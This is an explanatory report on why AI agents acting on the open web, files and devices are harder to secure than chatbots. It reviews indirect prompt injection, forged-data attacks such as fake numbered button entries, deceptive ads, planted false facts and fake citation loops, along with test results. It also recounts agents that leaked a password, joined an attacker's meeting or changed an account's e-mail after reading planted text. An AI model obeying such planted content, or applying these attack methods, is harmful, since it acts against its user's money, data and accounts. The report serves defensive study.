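# Why AI agents acting in uncontrolled environments are harder to secure than chatbots

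## How an agent differs from a chatbot, and what an attacker can reach

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads part of its environment, acts on it, and repeats until its task ends. Some agents operate a web browser, some type commands on a computer, and some steer robots. An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can read or change, including web pages, files, online services, other programs and physical objects. Nobody controls all of this environment, because strangers write web pages and e-mails, prices change while the agent is working, and a camera can pick up a misleading reflection. The agent acts with the permissions of the person who set it to work, and engineers can test it in only a small sample of the situations it will encounter. Agent security researchers study the resulting attacks and accidents, and the software that might contain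 them.

A simple chatbot is much easier to secure than an agent. It replies to a person, who decides what to do with the text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that input and output filters cover such a model because it takes one input and emits one output. An agent keeps state between sessions, plans over many steps and calls privileged tools such as code interpreters and payment services. Filters are imperfect even for chatbots. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents Under Threat*, cite an automated attack that bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT and Llama-2 with a 90% success rate. Still, the chatbot's output after such an attack is text, which has no effect in the world until somebody acts on it. With agents, failures shift "from unsafe text to unsafe trajectories", according to Puppala, Hossain and colleagues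 in *Agent-Fence*. A trajectory is the whole run of steps an agent takes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, give altered file systems, unauthorised money transfers and robot movements as examples of where such a run can end.

### The loop

At step t the environment is in some state sₜ: the contents of every page, file, account and object that bears on the task. The agent never receives the state itself. It receives an observation,

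oₜ = O(sₜ),

which may be the text of one page, a screenshot or the output of a command. From the user's request g and the history so far, it chooses an action,

aₜ = π(g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

and the world moves on:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ).

The last term, wₜ, stands for everything else that happens in the meantime, such as another customer buying the last item in stock, a shop updating its site, or an attacker editing a page.

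The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It prepares observations, offers tools and carries out actions. Some harnesses give the model a text outline of the buttons, links and paragraphs on a page, and others give it a picture of the screen. Some pass along the last ten screenshots, while others pass only the current page, its address and the user's request, which leaves almost no history in the formula. These choices affect security because they determine which of a stranger's words reach the model. An instruction hidden in a label for blind users' screen readers appears in a text outline but not on the screen, while words inside a photograph appear on the screen but not in the outline.

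The formulas also show where an agent is vulnerable. O passes on whatever is in the state, including what strangers put there, and the model receives the request g and the observation o as one stream of text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. Deng and colleagues say a main cause is that agents cannot tell valid instructions from invalid ones in outside material. The state sₜ may also be out of date by the time aₜ takes effect. Because each action affects the next state, and therefore the next observation, an early mistake becomes part of what the agent reads later.

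For a plain chatbot, the action a is a message, and the environment changes only if a person acts on it. A chatbot with web search falls between a plain chatbot and an agent. It reads pages that strangers wrote, so its observations have the same weakness as an agent's, but its main output is still an answer to a person. Deng and colleagues mention users who alter YouTube transcripts to change what ChatGPT retrieves, and retrieved web text that leads an assistant to put phishing links in its replies. A search is also a small action, since the query leaves the user's machine and can contain private information, but the chatbot can't buy, delete or send anything.

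### A kettle

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the reviews of a kettle with those of competing models and order the best one. The agent works in the user's browser, which is already logged in to a large online shop and the user's email. It will read most of the following.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| The request | The user |
| Product titles, descriptions and pictures | The seller, who on an open marketplace may be almost anyone |
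| Customer reviews and answers to questions | Anyone with an account, including the seller's friends and competitors |
| Price, stock and delivery date | The seller and the shop's software, at any moment |
| Advertisements and sponsored listings | Anyone who pays for the space |
| Independent review sites | The site's owner, and often its commenters |
| The basket, past orders and saved addresses | The shop, the user, and the agent itself |
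| The e-mail inbox, for an order confirmation or a login code | Anyone who knows the user's address |

Only the first row comes from the user alone. The shop runs most of the pages, but its employees write very little of the text on a typical product page. A user who trusts the shop may still feel safe there.

The agent's actions vary just as much in the harm they can do. Putting a kettle in the basket costs nothing. Ordering one kettle, or ten, spends the user's money, though the user can usually get it back with some effort. Changing the delivery address can lose the user the parcel. Changing the account's e-mail address can lose the user the account, because password resets then go to the new address. A review or a message to a seller goes out under the user's name, and nobody can recall it once someone has read it. Even opening a page can leak information, because a web address can hold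 data. If an agent opens a stranger's link with the subject of the user's latest e-mail added to the end, the stranger receives that subject.

In each of these cases, the shop's servers receive an ordinary request from a logged-in customer. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. An attacker who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has that authority into doing it for them. The reviewer cannot change the user's delivery address, but can try to trick the agent into changing it by putting instructions in a review. Browsers have long used a rule called the same-origin policy to keep one site's content from reading or changing another's, but an agent that reads the shop in one tab and the inbox in another can carry text between them itself.

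A stranger's text can also mislead an agent without containing a command. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a proposed protocol for agent systems, lists forged price tags, product details and policy terms among the threats on web pages. If a page gives a false wattage for a kettle, an agent asked to buy the most powerful one can follow its user's instructions and still buy the wrong kettle.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

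A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker can and cannot change. In the usual threat model for agents in uncontrolled environments, the attacker wants a sale, money, private data or plain damage. The attacker can change part of the environment, such as a review, a listing, an e-mail, a file in a shared folder or a road sign, but cannot change the model, the harness or the user's request. In the notation above, the attacker acts only through w and through whatever earlier events have left in the state when the task begins.

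This threat model leaves out some real dangers, including malicious users who ask an agent to commit fraud or harass someone. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, separates these attacks from those that come from untrusted websites. The agent should refuse a malicious user's request, but if a website attacks it while it works for an honest user, it should still complete the task, such as buying a kettle. The threat model also excludes attackers who tamper with a model's training data to plant hidden behaviour, because they act before the agent opens a page.

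The risk depends greatly on how much of the environment the attacker controls. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), who built the *WASP* tests for web agents, argue that many earlier tests gave the attacker too much power. For example, an attacker who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's card number without hijacking an agent. In *WASP*, the attacker can open an issue on a copy of the software site GitLab, or write posts and comments on a copy of the forum Reddit, but cannot alter the layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's words or see inside the agent. In the kettle example, an attacker with this kind of access would be a reviewer or a marketplace seller.

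The restriction is sound for agents that stay on well-run sites. But an agent that follows search results will sometimes land on a site the attacker controls entirely. The objection is weaker there, because what the attacker wants to steal is on a different site where the user is logged in. "Part of the environment" therefore has to cover anything from one sentence on a legitimate page to an entire malicious page.

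Attackers also differ in what they know. The main attack text in the WASP tests mentions the user's task, which assumes the attacker knows it, and a weaker version leaves the task out. The assumption is reasonable in an online shop, because someone who reviews a kettle can guess that any agent reading the review is shopping for kettles.

Two kinds of failure need no attacker. In one, the environment breaks an assumption the agent has made. For example, the kettle costs £30 when the agent compares prices and £45 when it pays, or the seller has reused an old product page and the glowing reviews describe a different model. In the other, the agent harms the environment. It might click again when the confirmation page loads slowly and order two kettles, or cancel another order while tidying the basket. Deng and colleagues treat flawed plans as a threat in their own right, and cite work that describes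 an agent's step-by-step reasoning as an "error amplifier", in which a small early mistake grows over later steps. Chu makes the related point that authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when none of them is harmful alone. Software that searches incoming text for hostile instructions doesn't detect either kind of failure, because the text contains no such instructions.

### From four gaps to six traps

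The separate category for threats between agent and environment comes from Deng and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred papers, most from January 2022 to April 2024. They sort the field by four "knowledge gaps". Users give unpredictable input over many turns, some of it vague and some malicious. An agent's internal execution is complex and largely hidden, so problems are discovered late. Operational environments vary, and an agent that behaves well in one may not in another; their example is an agent that runs code on a remote server, with dangerous results. Finally, agents interact with outside entities that are assumed to be trustworthy but may not be.

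The category they call Agent2Environment grows out of the gap about varying environments. Under it they ask how environments "affect and are affected by agents", which leaves room for harm in both directions, and they distinguish four types:

- Simulated and sandbox environments, where they worry about users who grow attached to humanlike agents, and about misuse for misinformation and tailored persuasion.
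- Development and testing environments, where the question is whether a developer can trust the outside company that supplies the model.
- Computing resource management, meaning the system that shares out processors and memory. An attacker can exhaust those resources, or use one agent to interfere with another if the system isolates them poorly.
- The physical environment, where attackers can jam or spoof sensors, hardware can misread an agent's commands, and a wrong movement may do damage that nobody can undo.

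None of the four is a website or an inbox, so the list leaves out the shop in the kettle example. Deng and colleagues split their discussion of indirect prompt injection across three places. They introduce it as their example of untrusted outside entities, then discuss it at length under perception, which they tie to the gap about user input. They return to it under the supply chain of tools, which belongs to the gap about internal execution. Each placement makes sense, because an untrustworthy stranger wrote the malicious review, a web tool fetched it, and the agent perceives it. The list probably omits websites because the survey's literature review ended months before the large laboratories released agents that could click through any website.

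Scattering these attacks across categories hides what they have in common, which is that the attacker changed what the agent was reading and not the agent itself. From here on, this report therefore treats hostile content as part of the environment, whether it is on a web page, in a file or on a road sign. Later taxonomies have moved in the same direction. *SAFEFLOW* sorts its threats by web page, application and operating system. Zhang and colleagues criticize schemes that classify threats by component, including Deng's, for treating the parts of an agent in isolation when the worst threats often arise where the parts interact. Their own scheme also separates closely related attacks. It puts indirect prompt injection under reasoning and confused deputy attacks under execution, although in the kettle example a single review would cause both, one step apart. They do allow for attacks that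 pass from one level to the next.

By 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind had made the environment their starting point. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. It sorts traps into six categories by the part of the system each one targets. The last column below applies these categories to the kettle.

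| Category | Target | How it works | With the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands sit where software reads and people do not look, such as page code or image data | An instruction in the invisible label of a product photo |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording tilts the conclusion without giving any command | Dozens of reviews in the tone of a laboratory report |
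| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False entries in a knowledge base or stored memory resurface in later sessions | A saved note that the user always buys one brand |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands override safeguards, send out data or start further agents | A review that tells the agent to send the user's address to a stranger |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | One signal sets off the same behaviour everywhere | A false "last few left" notice that draws thousands of shopping agents |
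| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The agent's output exploits tiredness or trust in machines | A summary so long that the user approves the order unread |

The list covers the web far better than the one from 2024, but it includes only deliberate traps, not accidents, and its definition is limited to digital resources.

The evidence behind the six categories is uneven. "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", Franklin wrote in a post on X that appears in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, but the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical attack surface. In one kind of systemic trap, several agents each pick up a harmless-looking fragment of an attack and assemble the whole, which the paper calls more hypothetical at present. Part of the case for systemic traps rests on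 the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which involved trading algorithms but no language models. A proof of concept also shows only that an attack has worked somewhere, not how often it would work on an agent in ordinary use.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on what the experimenters counted. Franklin and colleagues report that simple injections on web pages partially commandeer agents in up to 86% of scenarios, a figure that comes from the WASP tests by Evtimov and colleagues. It is the result for one of thirteen combinations of model, harness and defence, in which OpenAI's o1 model received web content only as the output of tools. The 86% works out at 72 of 84 test cases, in which a second language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged that the injection had diverted it from the user's task. A separate check of the websites' final state found that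 the attacker had achieved the attack's goal in 14 cases, or 17%. If attack success rate means the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, as it usually should, then the rate for this combination was 17%, and the 86% measures how often the agent was diverted.

Small changes to the setup shift both rates. When the experimenters moved the description of the agent's abilities from one type of message to another, o1's rate of diversion fell from 86% to 58%. Across all thirteen combinations, its rate of diversion ranged from 17% to 86%, and the rate of completed attacks ranged from zero to 17%.

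The gap between diversion and completion is not very reassuring, because it reflects the agents' lack of skill. They started on the attacker's task and then clicked the wrong things, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence." Agents that were competent enough completed the attack. In one run, a GPT-4o agent asked to upvote a forum post followed a link that supposedly led to the upvote button's new location, arrived at the account settings, and replaced the user's e-mail address with the attacker's. Of the five agents that also attempted ordinary tasks on these sites, o1 solved the most, though only 21%, and also completed the most attacks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 17% is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do after a successful diversion.

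The tests may also have made the attacks easier to avoid. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of the user tasks in WASP, leaving a comment on an issue to say that work is under way, can be completed without reading the issue that contains the attack. In the paper's stronger version of the task, the agent must choose between two comments depending on what the issue says. Similarly, an agent asked to compare kettle reviews can't do its task without reading what strangers wrote.

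## Content that the agent takes for instructions or trusted data

Before the model can read a kettle review, the harness must convert the web page into input the model can process. Harnesses do this in three main ways, and each can pass the model text that the user never sees.

### From the page to the model

The simplest way to give an agent a web page is to pass it the page's code. The code contains everything on the page and much that never appears on the screen, such as programmers' comments and labels attached to elements. It is also easy to style text in the code so that people can't see it. On one fraudulent page, the security company Palo Alto Networks found text with a font size of zero, fully transparent text, white text on a white background, and text thousands of pixels beyond the edge of the screen. The page also used a script to assemble an instruction a moment after loading,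 so a scanner that inspects only the original file would miss it.

A second option is the accessibility tree, the text outline of a page that browsers produce for screen readers. The tree is much shorter than the page's code, and browsers leave out comments and any element that the page marks as not displayed. Text positioned off the screen usually stays in, because web designers legitimately use it to give blind users extra explanation.

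A screenshot leaves out most of this hidden text but shows any words inside pictures. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker can post an image containing written instructions as a comment or an advertisement. A person might see the image too, but people who give an agent a task often aren't watching the screen. Many harnesses combine a screenshot with the code or the tree, which makes the agent better at using pages but also exposes it to tricks that work through either input.

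### One stream of text

Hidden text would be harmless if the model could reliably tell that it came from a stranger. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a compact account of why it can't. Let I be the instructions, from the developer and the user, and D the data that the agent collects while it works. The harness joins them and sends both to the model, which returns an output LLM(I, D). An attacker adds some text A to the data. The injection succeeds if

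LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D),

which means that the model responds almost as it would if the attacker's text had been among the instructions.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a visitor typed part of a database command into a form and the database ran it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Harnesses put markers around the user's messages and tool results, and developers train models to give the user's messages priority. But a model learns what the markers mean from examples, so it usually follows them but is not guaranteed to.

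An agent that ignored every instruction it found on a page would fail at some ordinary tasks. A shop may require customers to choose a colour before they put a kettle in the basket, and an agent that disregards this can't buy the kettle. The agent has to follow some instructions from strangers and reject others, depending on what the user would want.

Training has still helped a great deal. Choi and colleagues ran 935 existing injection attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.2 with no added defences, and only 0.2% succeeded. However, nobody had adapted the attacks to that model, and an attacker who can keep trying may do much better. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

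### Commenters and advertisers

Site owners can put anything they like on their own pages, and anyone can send an e-mail. Even on somebody else's site, an attacker needs surprisingly little. Shapira and colleagues built a small travel website where visitors could leave comments, posted malicious comments on it, and asked four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to do ordinary tasks such as summarising the page.

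Shapira and colleagues wrote the comments to present the harmful step as a way of doing the user's task better, rather than ordering the agent to abandon that task. They call these task-aligned injections. After reading a claim that a fuller summary was available in a video meeting, Do Browser joined the attacker's meeting with the user's camera and microphone on. In other demonstrations, Do Browser revealed a saved Facebook password and posted a confession of theft on Twitter, and Browser Use sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker's server. Operator went to a different site after reading a claim that the page was out of date.

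The researchers ran Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20 times for each combination of attack and model. Between 80% and 100% of the attempts succeeded. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get on the first try, because the researchers sometimes reworded a comment to suit a model before it worked. They also used their own website, which had no moderators to delete a strange comment.

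Operator was harder to manipulate. It often asked for the user's approval before submitting anything, and it sometimes warned of a possible injection. Injections phrased as recommendations triggered these warnings less often than those phrased as commands. When the user had said that they were stepping away and wanted the whole task handled, Operator was more likely to post a comment without asking. People naturally say this to agents, so those who rely on an agent most may be the least protected.

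Advertisers reach more pages than commenters do, but ad networks limit what advertisers can show. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack within those limits. The attacker could supply only text, images and a link, and knew neither the user's task nor the model behind the agent. The ad claimed to be blocking content that the task required and offered a link to close it. The link instead opened the advertiser's page, and the researchers counted a click as a success.

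On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, an agent using GPT-4o clicked the ad in 73% of tasks when it received only the accessibility tree, and in 94% when it also received a screenshot. Claude 3.7's rates were 38% and 67%. UI-TARS, a smaller model trained specifically to operate computers, clicked in 22% of browser tasks on a different benchmark. Clicking rarely kept the agent from completing the user's task. With both the tree and the screenshot, the GPT-4o agent completed 46% of its tasks with the ad present and 45% without it. Even with a warning written with knowledge of the attack, about half of the attempts still worked.

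An agent's click on a deceptive ad is dangerous because the advertiser controls everything on the next page and can continue the attack there without the ad network's restrictions. The click itself is a modest result, and people click on deceptive ads too. It is less certain whether a real network would run such an ad. Wang and colleagues argue that the commercial interests involved make the checks lenient, but they served the ads, mostly pop-ups, from their own software and did not submit any to a network.

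### Six copied websites

*AdInject* and *Mind the Web* show that particular attacks work. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what makes some attacks work better than others. They used copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, with three ordinary tasks on each. They planted 35 different injections in each of the 18 tasks, one at a time, for 630 combinations. Each injection pairs one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five known ways of manipulating language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to another site.

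| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. Korgul and colleagues read the results as a sign that more robust models also stay closer to their tasks. GPT-5 and Claude fit that description, but Llama doesn't. It completed so few ordinary tasks that some of its resistance may come from the incompetence that Evtimov and colleagues noticed in the WASP tests.

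Whether the injection was a button or a link mattered more than most of the persuasive wording. In a paired test on the copy of Gmail, Claude clicked 46% of the planted buttons but only 6% of links with the same text, and the gap was just as wide for the other two models in that test. Most ordinary websites let a commenter post a link but not a working button, so the 25% average, which includes both forms, probably overstates what an attacker could achieve in a comment box.

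The position of an injection also affected its success. On the copy of LinkedIn, the task was to find out where a job candidate had permission to work. Injections in the candidate's "About" section succeeded in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for those in a random post. The agent may give more weight to text in the "About" section because the answer is likely to be there. Korgul and colleagues also rewrote up to a fifth of some injections to mention the user's task. Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar site, and from 14 to 35 on the food delivery site. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample, but the increases are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' findings on task-aligned comments.

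In TRAP, by contrast, it made very little difference whether the agent received the page's code, the accessibility tree or a screenshot, and the planted text was visible in all three. *AdInject* found large differences, perhaps because a pop-up advertisement stands out more in a screenshot than in a list of elements. A harness designer can therefore block hidden text by choosing what to pass to the agent, but that won't stop an attack that is visible on the page.

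Attackers also don't need to know which model an agent uses, because they could develop an injection against the most resistant model available and expect it to work on most of the others. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, worked on the other five 82.5% of the time on average.

### Hijacking an agent and giving it back

An agent that abandons its task will make its user suspicious. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this by having the agent carry out the attacker's task partway through the user's task, then return to the user's. The attacker places three passages of text along the agent's likely route. The first gives harmless directions that seem to help with the user's task. The second presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must complete first. The third sends the agent to a restricted part of the site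 to complete that goal, then back to the user's task.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, in extended versions of the WASP websites where the agent had to move through many pages to find an answer. On the GitLab copy, the agent completed the attacker's whole goal in 67% of the longest tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 50% of the shortest. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so each is probably based on only 24 cases. Across all the long web tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs, compared with 17% for the best older attack.

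These rates are far above the 17% that Evtimov and colleagues recorded as their worst case, but Liu and colleagues' tests were more favourable to the attacker. They simplified the harmful operations so that an agent would not appear safe merely because it lacked the skill to complete them. Their attacker could also write in three places and knew how the pages were connected, which fits a site owner better than a reviewer. The attack was not always discreet, since the share of user tasks completed fell from 92% to 42% on medium-length GitLab tasks.

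The defences tested made the attack less successful, but they had drawbacks. On the long GitLab tasks, a warning in the agent's standing instructions cut the attacker's success rate from 67% to 29%. Software that checked each page piece by piece and removed suspicious text cut it to 4%. With that software, however, the agent finished only 50% to 58% of its users' tasks, compared with 75% under attack with no defence and 96% with no attack. Removing the malicious directions is difficult here because they resemble the directions the agent needs.

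Long tasks may themselves make agents easier to hijack. In a separate test on folders of files, an agent that had gone deeper was more likely to stay on its current path, even a wrong one, and attacks on it succeeded more often.

### Forged data

In all of these attacks, the agent does something the attacker suggested. Choi and colleagues describe another kind, agent data injection, in which the agent follows only its user's instructions but acts on forged data. They divide the agent's data into two parts. Trusted data, T, comes from the harness or from a service's own records, such as the sender's address on an e-mail. Untrusted data, U, is whatever strangers can write, such as the body of the e-mail. The attack succeeds if

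LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

The attacker's text A sits among the untrusted data, and the model treats it as trusted data.

Many web harnesses give the model a numbered list of the elements on a page. When the model asks to click a number, the harness looks it up in a private table and clicks the corresponding element. Suppose an agent is summarising reviews of a kettle, and the shop's "Buy now" button is number 3. An attacker can load the page in advance to find that number, then write a review that imitates a list entry for a button that shows more reviews, also numbered 3. The agent has a good reason to press such a button, so it asks for number 3, and the harness clicks "Buy now" and buys the kettle.

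The review contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to detect. Choi and colleagues tested one such filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, and it flagged none of their 108 data injections. A monitor that checks whether the agent has strayed from its user's task does little better, because the agent is still working on that task.

The forgery doesn't have to be exact. Ordinary software uses precise punctuation to separate items, so programmers can protect it by altering that punctuation in a visitor's text. A language model interprets punctuation loosely, so it can still accept a forgery after this change. In tests with JSON, a common format for labelled data, GPT-5.2 accepted forged entries about 42% of the time when the harness had altered their quotation marks, and 39% of the time when the attacker had used dollar signs instead.

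Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser clicked buttons the attacker chose. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which write and run software, accepted a comment that a stranger had disguised as a project maintainer's and ran the command in it. These three also approved malicious code after reading a forged record that showed a harmless version of it.

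Asking the user for approval did not prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome requested permission to click without identifying the element. The coding agents gave sensible-sounding reasons for their actions, but those reasons came from the forged data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible in these products, and the researchers measured in separate tests how often it works.

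In those tests, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted forged page elements in 33% to 100% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini had the highest. All of these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so the sample was probably very small. A larger test used AgentDojo, a simulated office with e-mail, files and a bank account. Data injections succeeded 49% of the time against an agent that had resisted nearly all of the 935 ordinary injections.

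One simple defence is to label page elements with random codes instead of consecutive numbers. The attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas uses such codes and a reviewer can't predict the one for the "Buy now" button. When Choi and colleagues added random codes to their own tests, the success rate for forged page elements fell to zero, though it returned to between 60% and 100% if the attacker guessed the code.

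Random codes protect labels better than they protect lists. In AgentDojo they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from 49% to 29%. For example, an attacker could still add a false payment to a bank statement, and an agent adding up the payments would include it without checking its code. Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. With CaMeL the agent completed 37% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83% with random codes and 87% without any defence.

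### Injected text on the public web

All the success rates above come from researchers' own tests. To find prompt injections written by other people, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's staff first searched for typical phrases, then used the Gemini model to assess whether each passage seemed out of place, and finally checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

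Much of what remained was not an attack on anyone. Some website owners hid jokes, such as an instruction to change the tone of a summary. Others asked AI systems to include useful context or to leave the site alone, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses inserted text to make assistants recommend them over their competitors, a form of manipulation familiar from search engines.

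Google also found a smaller malicious group, which included a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. It judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed, and most of the malicious text looked like individuals experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the growth may be from a very small base. The search left out most social media and would have missed any injection that avoided the usual phrases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) similarly concludes that such text is already on the web and is a growing source of tension between websites and automated readers.

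Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, describes them as "actively weaponized". Its main example is the page with the invisible text, which it reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. This was a serious effort by a real fraudster, but the company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in use. The company can rarely tell which attacks worked, so it grades them by what the attacker intended, and even a clumsy command to delete a database counts as "critical".

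Other security companies have found attempts with clearer criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler discovered. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would find them. *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, also from Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Forcepoint found ten injections aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani added that the damage depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

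There is therefore good evidence of attempts but not of actual harm. Searching web pages can't settle whether harm occurred, because it finds what people wrote, not what agents did after reading it. Better evidence would have to come from the agents' records or from users who noticed a loss, but users have little reason to look for one if a hijacked agent still finished its task.

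## Misleading environments that give no instructions

An agent shopping for a kettle could buy the wrong one even if it never obeyed instructions on a web page and always knew which text came from third parties. It has to rely on other people's information about each kettle's wattage, price and reliability, and it can correctly identify who wrote that information and still be wrong to rely on it.

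A false fact is an untrue statement that the agent uses in its work, such as a claim about an invented safety test. Deceptive design makes a harmful step look like an ordinary part of the task, as when a survey asks for a bank card number on its last page. A false path is a set of links that wastes the agent's effort by leading back to one another or to nothing useful.

### False facts in search results

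Zhan, Zhou and colleagues tested false facts and false paths on the same models in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026). For false facts, they took 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset and asked each agent whether a claim was true. The agent's search returned ten passages, including one, three or five false ones that the researchers had planted. The agent could decline to judge, but it had no other source to check.

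The researchers measured what they call the drift rate. If r is the agent's verdict, y is the truth and ⊥ means that the agent declined to judge, then

DR = P(r ≠ y | r ≠ ⊥).

An attack success rate is a share of all attempts, whereas the drift rate leaves out cases in which the agent declined to judge, so declining doesn't count as a mistake. If an agent judges 30 claims wrongly and 30 correctly and declines to judge 40, its drift rate is 50%, although the attacker obtained a wrong answer in only 30% of attempts. The drift rate also includes mistakes that the agent would have made without any attack, so the first column below is needed for comparison.

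| Model | No false passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5% | 33% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| All five | 8% | 40% | 56% | 58% |

A single false passage raised the average from 8% to 40%, and four more added only 18 points. The first may have had such a large effect because it addressed the claim directly, while the genuine passages only touched on it. An attacker may therefore need to get only one page into the top ten results.

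The tone of the passage also affected the drift rate, which was 55% for the flat style of a news agency, 42% for a formal style full of citations, and 37% for gossip. In one case, the planted text made a false claim about a New Zealand law in plain legal language and mentioned unnamed "legal reviews", and GPT-4o accepted the claim with high confidence.

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident ("results prove"), 14.5% of the time compared with 6.8%. They warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. These percentages represent about ten errors and five errors across all the models, so this finding needs a larger test.

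### Links that lead nowhere

To test false paths, the researchers asked agents to review the scientific literature on a subject. The agents could search for papers, open one and list the papers it cited. Most of the papers were real, but some were fake and cited one another in loops of two, three or five papers. For example, an agent looking for influential work on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, might find a fake survey with 450 citations. Its references led to two more fake papers and then back to the survey.

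Qwen2.5 opened at least one fake paper in 96% of runs, GPT-4o in 95%, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. After opening one, these agents spent 43% to 73% of their paper lookups on fakes. Llama 3 opened a fake in only 6% of runs, but it hardly used its tools, so Zhan and colleagues treat it as untested. It opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those.

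The paper says the traps cause "infinite loops", which overstates what happened. Each agent had only ten tool calls, which kept runs short, and agents circled back repeatedly in 0.9% of runs. In 31% they circled back once, and in 27% they opened fake papers without returning to any. In many of these runs, the agent did more serious harm by citing the fake papers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, for example, listed the invented survey of Adam among the key papers. Claude often noticed that a well-known paper was missing from the results and relied on its training instead.

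The researchers repeated both tests on newer models, with up to 100 cases each.

| Model | Drift rate, 5 false passages in 10 | Runs that entered the fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

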